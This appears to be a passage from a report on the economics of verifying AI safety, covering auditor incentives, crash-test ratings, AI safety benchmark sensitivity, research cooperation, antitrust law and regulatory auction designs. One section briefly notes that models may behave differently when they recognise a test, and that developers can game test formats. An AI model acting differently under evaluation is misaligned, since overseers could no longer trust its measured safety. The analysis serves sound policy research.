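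Protection against the tested hazards rises by 26 per cent, and protection against the others falls by 37 per cent. If the two kinds are equally dangerous to patients, total protection falls by 5 per cent, even though A's score has improved and A has faked nothing. The loss in this example would be smaller if the prize were smaller, if A could hire more engineers, or if work on the tested hazards also helped with the others.

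### Who pays the auditor

A developer doesn't need to manipulate its own system if it can influence the person who checks it. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, a 1996 court order required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

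Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Of the 473 plants in their two-year experiment, they left 240 under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a common pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

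Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but the colleges measured the same plants and found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. A pass mark encourages readings just below the limit, because a plant gains little by appearing much cleaner. If the regulator had rewarded the cleanest plant, auditors would have had a reason to report even lower figures.

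Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules made such readings about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few extremely high readings under the old rules also raise the estimate, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it.

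In the old market, auditors had a financial incentive to be inaccurate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. An auditor who invented a reading saved the cost of taking it, so the cost of manipulation in the model would be negative here.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison.

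The same project tested whether more frequent government inspections would be enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by Duflo and colleagues, reports a preliminary analysis in which randomly chosen plants received 3.1 inspections a year and the others received 1.4. The regulator sent the first group more citations and threatened more of them with closure, but it imposed hardly any more of the costly penalties, and the group's pollution didn't fall significantly. A safety contest could have the same weakness if an outside body reported its findings and the buyer ignored them.

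### When makers strengthen only the side being tested

Car safety shows how a rating can work well and still distort what manufacturers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier, at 40 miles an hour. This kind of crash can bypass the main structure that protects people in other frontal collisions.

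At first, about 10 per cent of the cars earned a "good" rating and 40 per cent a "poor" one. Manufacturers responded by strengthening the passenger compartment, extending bumpers and lengthening side airbags (IIHS, 2017). Two thirds of 2017 models earned a good rating, and by 2023 virtually every car did, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

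These changes seem to have saved lives. IIHS compared frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the type and weight of the vehicle and who was driving. Drivers of cars with a good rating were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars with a poor one. The comparison covers all frontal crashes because the records don't identify the kind that the test imitates, so the benefit in that kind is probably larger. Careful drivers might also choose highly rated cars, and the adjustments may not fully account for that.

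For the first few years, though, IIHS crashed only the driver's side of each car. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that when its engineers tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, only one performed well enough for a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. The structure of the worst, a Toyota RAV4, collapsed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's.

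The RAV4 and a Nissan Rogue looked different on the driver and passenger sides. Two other models looked symmetrical but protected passengers much worse than drivers, so IIHS concluded that an inspector couldn't rely on appearance. The remaining three had broadly similar structures on both sides.

Every car has a driver but not always a passenger, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly. So this wasn't simple cheating, and drivers really were safer. But buyers could learn little about the passenger seat from a good rating, just as a developer's score on tested hazards may be little guide to untested ones.

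A different crash test, using 40 per cent of the car's width, showed no such gap in the two vehicles that IIHS checked. IIHS says this is because many models are sold worldwide, and countries where people drive on the left test the other side. Strengthening only one side wouldn't satisfy both sets of testers. Only IIHS ran the narrower test. It later added a passenger-side rating, and by 2023 nearly every car it tested did well on both sides.

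### How far AI safety scores depend on the test

AI developers can sometimes gain more from how a test is run than from a realistic amount of safety work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four sets of safety questions, with 60,112 scored answers in the main study. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that controls what a model receives and what happens to its answers.

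The largest shifts came from changing the question format. In a smaller experiment with five models, Gringras asked the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised measured safety by 4.8 percentage points on bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy. He scored the two formats by different methods, so the gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and don't show that the models became safer.

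Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than 2 points. The third splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the copies were no longer answering the original question.

The average obscures differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, this scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8, so the difference between their scores shifted by 35.6 points. Even if a judge tested both developers' models under the same conditions, the choice of conditions could decide which developer won.

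Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single score combining all four tests at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.88. He concludes that such a score shouldn't decide whether a developer may release a model. His study is limited to fairly ordinary failings, not catastrophic risks, and he built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. He calls for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model.

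Some of this variation acts like random noise, but a developer that can choose the test conditions can use it to manipulate the result. Suppose A and B have equally safe systems, each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and A reports its result in a format that adds 10. A then wins 76 per cent of the time, at no extra expense. An outside body can fix the format, but developers can then prepare for that format alone, as some car manufacturers did when a crash test covered only the driver's side. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

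### Why too little verification takes place

Better checks cost money, and the people who would benefit from them often aren't the ones who would have to pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the AI economy around this problem. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the work falls much less, because verification depends on scarce human time and expertise. AI systems can therefore do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to check.

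A company that deploys an unchecked system keeps the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. Skipping the check can therefore be more profitable even if the expected harm exceeds what the company saves. A company that pays for a thorough check bears the whole cost, although much of the benefit goes to others. Catalini and colleagues recommend that governments treat the means of verification as a public good and make companies liable for more of the harm they cause.

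Buyers face a similar problem. Suppose a better safety test would cost €6 million to develop and would be worth €4 million to each of three health services. Together they would gain €12 million, but none would pay for the test alone. Each would also prefer to let the others pay and then read the published results.

Using AI to check AI could make verification less expensive, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, which would create false confidence. They expect trusted verification to become a competitive advantage, which would give companies some reason to invest in it. But this works only if customers want accuracy and can recognise it. In Gujarat, the customers for the audits were the plants, and the people who breathed the air had no say in choosing the auditors.

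### Making manipulation more expensive

The outside body can punish manipulation directly by rechecking systems after release. If a developer expects to lose *f* for every point of manipulation, on top of the cost of the manipulation itself, it chooses *m* = (*Vg* − *f*)/*k* and stops manipulating once *f* reaches *Vg*. With a contract worth 100 and a standard deviation of 10, manipulation stops at an expected loss of 2.8 per point. If the outside body rechecks one system in five and always measures the inflation correctly, the fine has to be about 14 per point. Real safety stays at 2.8 because developers aren't fined for honest work.

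The necessary fine grows with the prize. If the contract were worth 200, the fine would have to be about 28 per point. A buyer who offers more money without raising the fine will get more manipulation along with more safety. The buyer could make the fine easier to collect by holding back part of the contract payment until the later check.

Checks after release can also reduce noise. Averaging two tests with independent errors lowers the standard deviation from 10 to 7.1 and raises real safety from 2.8 points to 4.0. But if the second test is as easy to manipulate as the first and carries no fine, manipulation rises from 11.3 points to 16.0. A second test does more good if it raises *k*, perhaps by examining how the system behaves in hospitals, where a developer can't easily prepare it for particular questions. If *k* rises to 1, manipulation falls to 4.0. However, patients are already using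 the system by the time the outside body discovers a problem.

Random assignment raises *k* because an auditor can no longer attract customers by being lenient. It doesn't stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope that A will later hire it as a consultant. This may be a serious problem in AI if only a few organisations can test the leading systems. Gujarat, by comparison, had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

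Assigning auditors to developers can also add noise to a contest. If A draws a strict auditor and B a lenient one, their scores partly reflect the auditors' strictness. If strictness varies between auditors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard deviation rises from 10 to 11.2, and each developer adds 2.5 points of safety instead of 2.8. The health service can avoid this by choosing one auditor at random to examine both systems.

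Payment from a common pool stops a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report. But pooled payment achieves little by itself, as Duflo and colleagues point out, because a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one. Randomly assigning auditors also requires the pool, because an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests has a reason to skip some of them. A pool can also reduce noise by paying for tests that no single buyer would finance, so it is the most direct answer to the shortage of verification.

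The reforms in Gujarat were fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant a year. They value the reduction in pollution at roughly $7,300 per plant, but say this estimate is too uncertain to rule out a net benefit of zero. In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

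Unannounced tests raise *k* by making it harder to prepare for particular questions. For example, when IIHS tests the strength of car roofs, it chooses the side at random, so manufacturers have to reinforce both, according to Kelsey Mays, an editor at Cars.com. An outside body could likewise keep its questions secret until the test. It should give both developers the same questions, because otherwise one might win by drawing an easier set.

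A surprise test gives a developer reason to fix everything the judge might test, but only if the prize is large enough to cover all the repairs. Suppose, leaving B aside, that A's system has ten hazards, the health service tests for one of them, and A wins 100 if it has fixed that one. If A knows which hazard the service will test for, it fixes only that one. If the service chooses at random, each repair raises A's chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth 10. A will then fix all ten hazards if each repair costs 8, but none if each costs 12, even though an announced test would have led it to fix one.

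## Should rivals develop safety methods together before they compete?

A and B could develop safety methods together before they compete for the health service's contract. This would cost less than separate research, but a method that both developers have can't help either win a contest to be safest, so the prize gives neither a reason to pay for joint research.

Suppose the €4 million project to detect deception, from the earlier example, has a 50 per cent chance of success. If A and B each run one and keep the results secret, on average one of the two systems gets a working method. A single shared project achieves the same average at half the cost. If they run two projects with different approaches and share the results, they spend as much as they would separately, but both systems get a working method 75 per cent of the time.

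A health service that can reliably identify the safer system does no better under that last arrangement than with two secret projects. In both cases it has a 75 per cent chance of finding a system with a working method. The benefit of sharing goes to the other developer's customers.

### Research that leaks to rivals

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) introduced the standard model of this choice for research that lowers production costs. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. If one firm's research lowers its cost per unit by €1, the rival's cost per unit falls by β euros, free of charge, where the *spillover* β is between 0 and 1.

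Let *K* be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the initial cost per unit, *b* the slope of demand (how fast the price falls as output rises), and γ the cost of research. A firm that decides alone does this much research, measured by how far it lowers the firm's own unit cost:

(2 − β)*K* / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two firms choose their research levels to maximise their joint profit, each does

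(1 + β)*K* / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

Cooperation here means only that the firms agree on how much research to do. The spillover stays the same, and they still compete for customers afterwards. With *b* = 1 and γ = 2, the formulas give these amounts for each firm.

| Spillover β | Deciding alone | Deciding together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26*K* | 0.16*K* |
| 0.5 | 0.22*K* | 0.22*K* |
| 0.8 | 0.18*K* | 0.31*K* |
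| 1 | 0.14*K* | 0.40*K* |

Cooperation raises research only when β is above one half. A firm's research helps its rival by leaking, but it also hurts the rival by letting the firm sell at a lower price and take some of the rival's sales. A firm that decides alone ignores both effects. Firms that decide together take them into account, so they do more research if it helps the rival overall, as it does when β is above one half, and less if it hurts the rival.

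With these numbers, cooperation raises each firm's profit by about 7 per cent whether β is 0.8 or 0.2, but it cuts research by 40 per cent when β is 0.2. So if two rivals want to coordinate their research, that isn't evidence that they will do more of it.

Sharing results has a different effect because it raises β. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that more knowledge flows between members of a research cooperative than between separate firms. They give integrated laboratories as an example of how β could reach 1. When β is 0.2, two firms that set their budgets separately each do 0.26*K* of research. Each does 0.16*K* if they only agree on budgets, and 0.40*K* if they also share everything they learn. If they share everything but still set their budgets separately, each does only 0.14*K*, because it can rely on the other's work.

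### What changes when the reward is a prize

The model fits AI safety in that there are few leading developers, they do research before they compete for customers, and they learn from each other's work. But in the model, cheaper production lets firms sell more, so both can profit from research that both use. A ranking rule instead awards the same prize however safe the two systems are.

In the earlier contest, a contract worth 100 and a test with a standard deviation of 10 points lead each developer to add 2.8 points of safety. If a share β of each improvement spills over to the rival's system, one more point puts a developer only 1 − β points further ahead. Each then adds 2.3 points when β is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. Including what it receives from the rival, each system gains 2.7 points in the first case and 1.0 in the second. If A and B set their budgets together, they would add nothing,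 whatever β is, because one of them gets the contract anyway.

There is again a case for cooperation if safety earns the developers something besides the prize. Suppose each point of safety in either system is worth 1 to both A and B, because an accident at one would frighten the other's customers too. A developer that decides alone then adds 2.8(1 − β) + (1 + β) points, while developers that decide together each add 2(1 + β). Cooperation therefore raises the number of points each developer adds from 2.4 to 3.6 when β is 0.8, but lowers it from 3.5 to 2.4 when β is 0.2.

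In this example, cooperation raises investment when β is above 0.48. If the contract were worth 200, β would have to be above 0.70. A buyer who offers a larger safety prize therefore has more reason to want developers to set their research budgets separately.

### Which safety work spreads

According to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's correction, general research spills over to rivals more than work on a specific application does. In AI, a published method for detecting deception could help every developer, while fixing one system's particular faults would probably help rivals much less. The model therefore implies that developers should fund general methods jointly and work on their own systems separately.

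Developers can also limit spillovers by keeping their work secret, and they have more reason to when a safety method makes a system more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgments of its answers. It can improve both safety and performance, so a company that shares such a method may also help a rival build a better product.

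Bucknall and colleagues write about the risks of cooperation between rival countries, but companies face similar ones. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They find it less risky to cooperate on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI than on infrastructure or evaluations. Verification often only confirms something a developer has already said, such as how much computing power it used to train a system, whereas an evaluation can reveal what the system can do.

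### When one failure hurts every company

Customers can easily see whether an AI system solves their problem, but it is hard for them to tell whose system is safer because serious safety failures are rare. If one developer's system harms patients, for example, some hospitals may stop buying medical AI from anyone. That gives its competitors a reason to help it avoid accidents.

Suppose each developer would lose 40 if either one's system failed, and a safety method lowers a system's chance of failure by 5 percentage points. If A already has the method, giving it to B reduces A's expected loss by 2. But A gains more by keeping it secret if doing so raises A's chance of winning a contract worth 100 by more than 2 percentage points. A prize for safety can therefore discourage sharing that would have happened without the prize.

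If nobody has the method yet, the developers face the same problem as the three health services that each wanted the others to pay for a better test. The method costs 5 to develop and is worth 4 to each developer once both systems use it, so neither would pay to develop it alone. Companies may therefore share existing methods readily but do too little research on new ones.

A contract can solve this problem for two developers. It is harder with six, because any one of them can refuse to join and still read what the others publish. The members could keep their results to themselves, but the outsider's system would then be less safe, and an accident with it would hurt them all.

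### What AI companies have pooled

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which leading AI companies cooperate on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The forum's AI Safety Fund, which began with $10 million, supports independent researchers, so members can share the cost of some research without opening their laboratories to one another. The members also have a voluntary agreement to share information, announced in March 2025. They have published few details about it, so outsiders can't easily judge how much useful knowledge it spreads.

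In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on models the other had already released. The companies presented the exercise partly as a demonstration that rivals can work together on safety. It also put each company's models through tests that the company hadn't designed.

In such an exchange, each company has a reason to look for faults in its rival's models, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who had a reason to overlook pollution because the plants paid them. But two companies that test each other might both be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment. The main limitation in 2025 was that customers were already using the models. An exchange before release could prevent more harm, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

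In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the work includes joint research.

Members of Project Glasswing, a consortium run by Anthropic, use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and they share technical information and good practice. *The "Safety" Cartel* objects that members get exclusive access to a powerful model. Restricting access may keep the model away from attackers, but it can put companies outside the consortium at a disadvantage.

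### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that cooperate with rivals risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition. In the United States, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against the harm it does. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that legal uncertainty can deter companies even from projects that would probably survive a challenge. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models.

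Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that existing law may already protect some of the most useful work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act applies the rule of reason to joint research under a contract. It also lets the companies limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. He thinks the act would probably cover rivals that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it offers only partial protection to companies that agree to slow development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination of that kind.

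Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Those guidelines protected some research ventures if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. A project involving most of the leading AI companies might not meet that condition. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a particular plan. An official answer would reassure them, but other companies or customers could still sue.

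Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a new antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

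Much of this criticism is about a request that goes beyond permission to share safety research. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies wanted an exemption that would let them slow development together. Not all the companies think they need one. InfoCom reports that Amodei suggested the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation, while Lehane thought it unnecessary.

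Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but several would welcome official guidance. One of them warns that a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably prevents courts applying the rule of reason from excusing an agreement that harms competition just because it improves safety. If so, companies would have to show that their project also helps competition. That should be easier for a common safety test, which lets customers compare products, than for an agreement to delay a release.

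Antitrust law can also protect safety research. In the laboratory contests described earlier, rivals who could talk usually agreed to spend almost nothing. An exemption for all cooperation on safety might let AI developers make the same kind of agreement about their safety budgets. A narrower exemption could let them share results and fund joint projects but still forbid agreements that limit what each spends on its own.

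D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model gives a reason to keep such cooperation out of the product market. When β is 0.8, firms that cooperate only on research produce 1.04*K* in total, compared with 0.88*K* without any cooperation. If they also set output together, they do even more research but produce only 0.84*K*, so customers pay higher prices.

### Sharing the test and competing on the result

Developers can share ways of measuring safety without sharing the methods that make their own systems safe. Car manufacturers already compete this way when IIHS puts their cars through the same crash test. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes something similar for AI, in which companies and civil society would develop baseline standards under government supervision and the market would reward companies that exceed them.

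If A and B pool their knowledge of testing, they can make the common test more precise, which strengthens the incentive to invest. Sharing their safety methods would weaken that incentive if the contract were their only reward.

Developers may not want a more precise test, because it lowers their expected profits under a ranking rule. Under a pass-mark rule, two careful developers gain if the test fails fewer careful systems, but they have no such reason to make sure it fails careless ones. Developers can contribute technical knowledge, but the buyer or an outside body should choose the final test and set the standard.

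Established companies might also favour a test that suits their own systems. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading developers set the rules for everyone else. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts points out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

A safety test can favour the developers who wrote it, even if nobody intended that. Suppose developers A and B each write half the questions in a test, and a third developer, C, writes none. All three systems are equally safe and would pass 70 per cent of unfamiliar questions, but A and B pass 90 per cent of the questions they wrote themselves. A and B then score 80 per cent and C scores 70. An outside body can prevent this by using the developers' testing methods to write new questions and keeping those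 questions secret until the test.

Relying on one common test is also risky, because a hazard it misses may go unnoticed in every system. Suppose A's test and B's test each detect a certain hazard 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If both developers use only A's test, they miss the hazard 30 per cent of the time. If they run both tests on each system, they miss it 9 per cent of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the advantage of separate tests in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models instead of agreeing on a single set.

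## How could a regulator or the market reward verified safety?

A health service can reward only the developers that want its contract, and it can't stop the others from selling unsafe systems elsewhere. A regulator may control permission to sell, which every developer wants, and can build a safety contest around it.

### An auction for permission to sell

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes the published design closest to a safety contest. The regulator announces a safety standard, a deadline, a date from which developers may sell systems that pass, and an extra reward such as a tax credit or faster review. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its system. The regulator scores the systems, bars any that fall below the standard, and pairs the rest at random. Developers may sell both systems in a pair,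 but only the safer one earns the extra reward. A developer whose system fails doesn't recover what it spent, as in an all-pay auction.

Every system that passes goes on sale on the same date, so a developer gains nothing by finishing long before the deadline. If the extra reward for safety is faster review, the safer developer reaches the market sooner.

Suppose it costs 40 to meet the standard. Without the extra reward, a developer gains nothing by spending more than 40. It spends exactly 40 if permission to sell is worth more than that, and otherwise stays out of the market.

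The extra reward changes this. Developers value it differently, and each knows only its own value, *v*. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of participants that value the reward at less than *v*, and *f*(*v*) the corresponding density. In equilibrium, developers that value the reward more also spend more. If a developer spends as much as one with value *z* would, it wins with probability *F*(*z*) and pays an extra *e*(*z*) on top of the 40. It therefore chooses *z* to maximise *v·F*(*z*) − *e*(*z*), which requires *v·f*(*z*) = *e*′(*z*). In equilibrium its best choice is to spend according to its own value, so *e*′(*v*) = *v·f*(*v*), and its total spending is

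40 + *v·F*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a developer that values the reward at *v* spends an extra *v*²/40. A developer that values it at 10 spends 42.5 in total and wins half the time, and one that values it at 20 spends 50 and always wins. Average spending is 43.3.

The reward also attracts more developers. A developer that values permission to sell at only 38 stays out when there is just a standard. If it also values the reward at 10, it expects to gain 5 from the contest for an extra 2.5, which is enough to make taking part worthwhile.

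On average, the two developers in a pair together spend 6.7 more than the standard requires, while the reward is worth 13.3 to the winner. That may be worthwhile if the reward is faster review, which costs the regulator little, but it is less attractive if the government has to pay a subsidy.

Bornstein and colleagues applied their formulas to assumed distributions of value and report that the extra reward raises compliance by 20 per cent and participation by 15 per cent. Compliance here means how much developers spend on meeting the standard, not how much safer their systems become. The gain in participation disappears when the standard is so cheap to meet that everyone takes part anyway, or so expensive that nobody does. The percentages are also rough, because the formulas count as rivals some developers that would stay out under the model's own rule for taking part. In a simulation of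 100,000 pairings, which checked the algebra but involved no real companies, a developer that spent up to 50 per cent more or less than the amount given by the formula always earned less.

The model's most important assumption is that safety always rises with spending, and that a given level of safety costs every developer the same. The safest developer is therefore always the biggest spender. Although the regulator checks results, it picks the same winners as it would by comparing budgets, so the model can't show what the regulator gains by checking.

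To support the assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained software to classify the gender of people in photographs. As they raised the minority group's share of the training photographs from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Balanced photographs cost more to collect, so in this case spending more made the software fairer. It is much less clear that spending more reliably protects against deception or misuse.

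They also assume that the regulator can reduce safety to a single score and measure it without error. They leave the testing procedure to future work, but suggest giving the regulator access to each system and deterring dishonesty with audits and legal action. Gringras' finding that a combined safety score may be very unreliable suggests that measuring safety this way is the hardest part of the design.

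Measurement error would also change how much safety a standard produces by itself. Suppose a developer has to add 10 points of safety to pass, adding *x* points costs *x*²/2, and permission to sell is worth 100. If the score is exact, the developer adds 10 points. If the score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer adds about 12, because a system exactly at the standard would fail half the time. The standard may therefore produce some of the safety margin that the extra reward is supposed to produce.

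### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Someone still has to assess developers' safety well. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets*, in which a government sets safety targets, licenses private regulators to enforce them, and requires every AI company to hire one. These regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find better or cheaper ways to check AI systems. They might have the power to demand audits, impose fines or revoke a company's licence.

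In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study how a government should pay these private regulators. They add regulators to Han and colleagues' race model. A thorough regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies but earns 1 unit less than a lax one, which catches none. Companies can see which kind they face before deciding whether to develop safely.

The government can pay a *bounty*, which a regulator receives only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Alternatively, it can offer what Bova and colleagues call a *vigilant incentive*, paying every regulator but taking the money back from any that failed to catch an unsafe company. The next table shows a regulator's profit when the payment is 1.2.

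| What companies do | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Develop safely only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row shows why bounties fail. When companies respond to the regulator, a thorough regulator deters them from developing unsafely, which leaves it with nobody to catch. It loses money and becomes lax, and the companies go back to developing unsafely. Under the vigilant incentive, a thorough regulator keeps its payment because nothing went wrong, while a lax one loses its payment.

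Regulators may still become complacent under the vigilant incentive, because a lax regulator earns more than a thorough one if companies always develop safely. In the simulations, some regulators therefore remain lax even where thorough ones would deter unsafe development.

The table also assumes that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovers only a fraction *d* of the misses, a lax regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. To make thoroughness worthwhile, the payment must then exceed 1/*d*, which is 2 if the government finds half the misses and 5 if it finds a fifth. The government therefore still needs its own inspectors, as Bova and colleagues emphasise.

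Bova and colleagues also compare regulatory markets with a government agency that catches unsafe companies equally often. The agency deters more unsafe development, but it also slows companies when the risk is low enough that society would benefit from faster progress. Private regulators stop investing when they can't deter anyone, which the researchers regard as a useful safeguard. That judgment depends on who suffers from a disaster, because slowing companies too much becomes a minor concern if people outside the industry would bear large losses.

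In the model, companies can't seek out a lenient regulator. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for a favourable one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. A government could assign private regulators at random, but the regulators would then no longer compete for customers, which was the reason for creating a market. They could still compete for licences or a larger share of the assignments.

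### When one company builds on another's model

Many companies sell products built on another company's language model. If the health service buys such a product, a reward for the product's safety may not reach the company that trained the model.

In the supply chain Tsoy analyzes, the model provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each product firm. The firms do further safety training and compete for customers. Only the firms are penalized for accidents, through fines or lost reputation, so the provider gains from safety only through its fees.

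Safety investment lowers a firm's expected accident costs, so the firm can sell more and take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole gains much less. Suppose the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling safety data halves accident costs. By his formulas, two competing firms each use 15 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, and five firms each use 53 per cent more.

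More competition doesn't always make products safer. Each firm in the five-firm market uses 17 per cent less data than each firm in the two-firm market, because it sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. Competition makes firms invest more than they would choose together, but it can also lower that joint amount.

The provider may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the firms' benefit in fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and must quadruple its data to double the firms' benefit. If the firms also do some safety training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit.

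In that case, the finished products are no less safe, because the firms add enough training to reach the same total whatever the provider does. But when the provider underinvests, every firm repeats work that the provider could have done once. Products become less safe only if the provider does enough that the firms add nothing, but less than would be best for the industry. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

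He studies ordinary errors such as bad advice and toxic language. His results don't cover catastrophic risks, for which a firm might never pay the full cost.

### How a weak standard can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that setting standards for finished products can make those products less safe. Regulators may still prefer such standards, since the danger often depends on how people use the products.

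In the simplest model, an upstream company develops an AI system with some level of safety, and a downstream company then makes it safer. They share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split revenue equally, each unit of safety earns 1, and adding *x* units costs *x*². Each company then adds 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5.

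Now the regulator requires the downstream company's product to reach at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the requirement can still do harm because the upstream company moves first and knows that the downstream company must meet it. The upstream company can add nothing and let the downstream company do all the work of reaching the minimum. The next table shows the result for different minimums.

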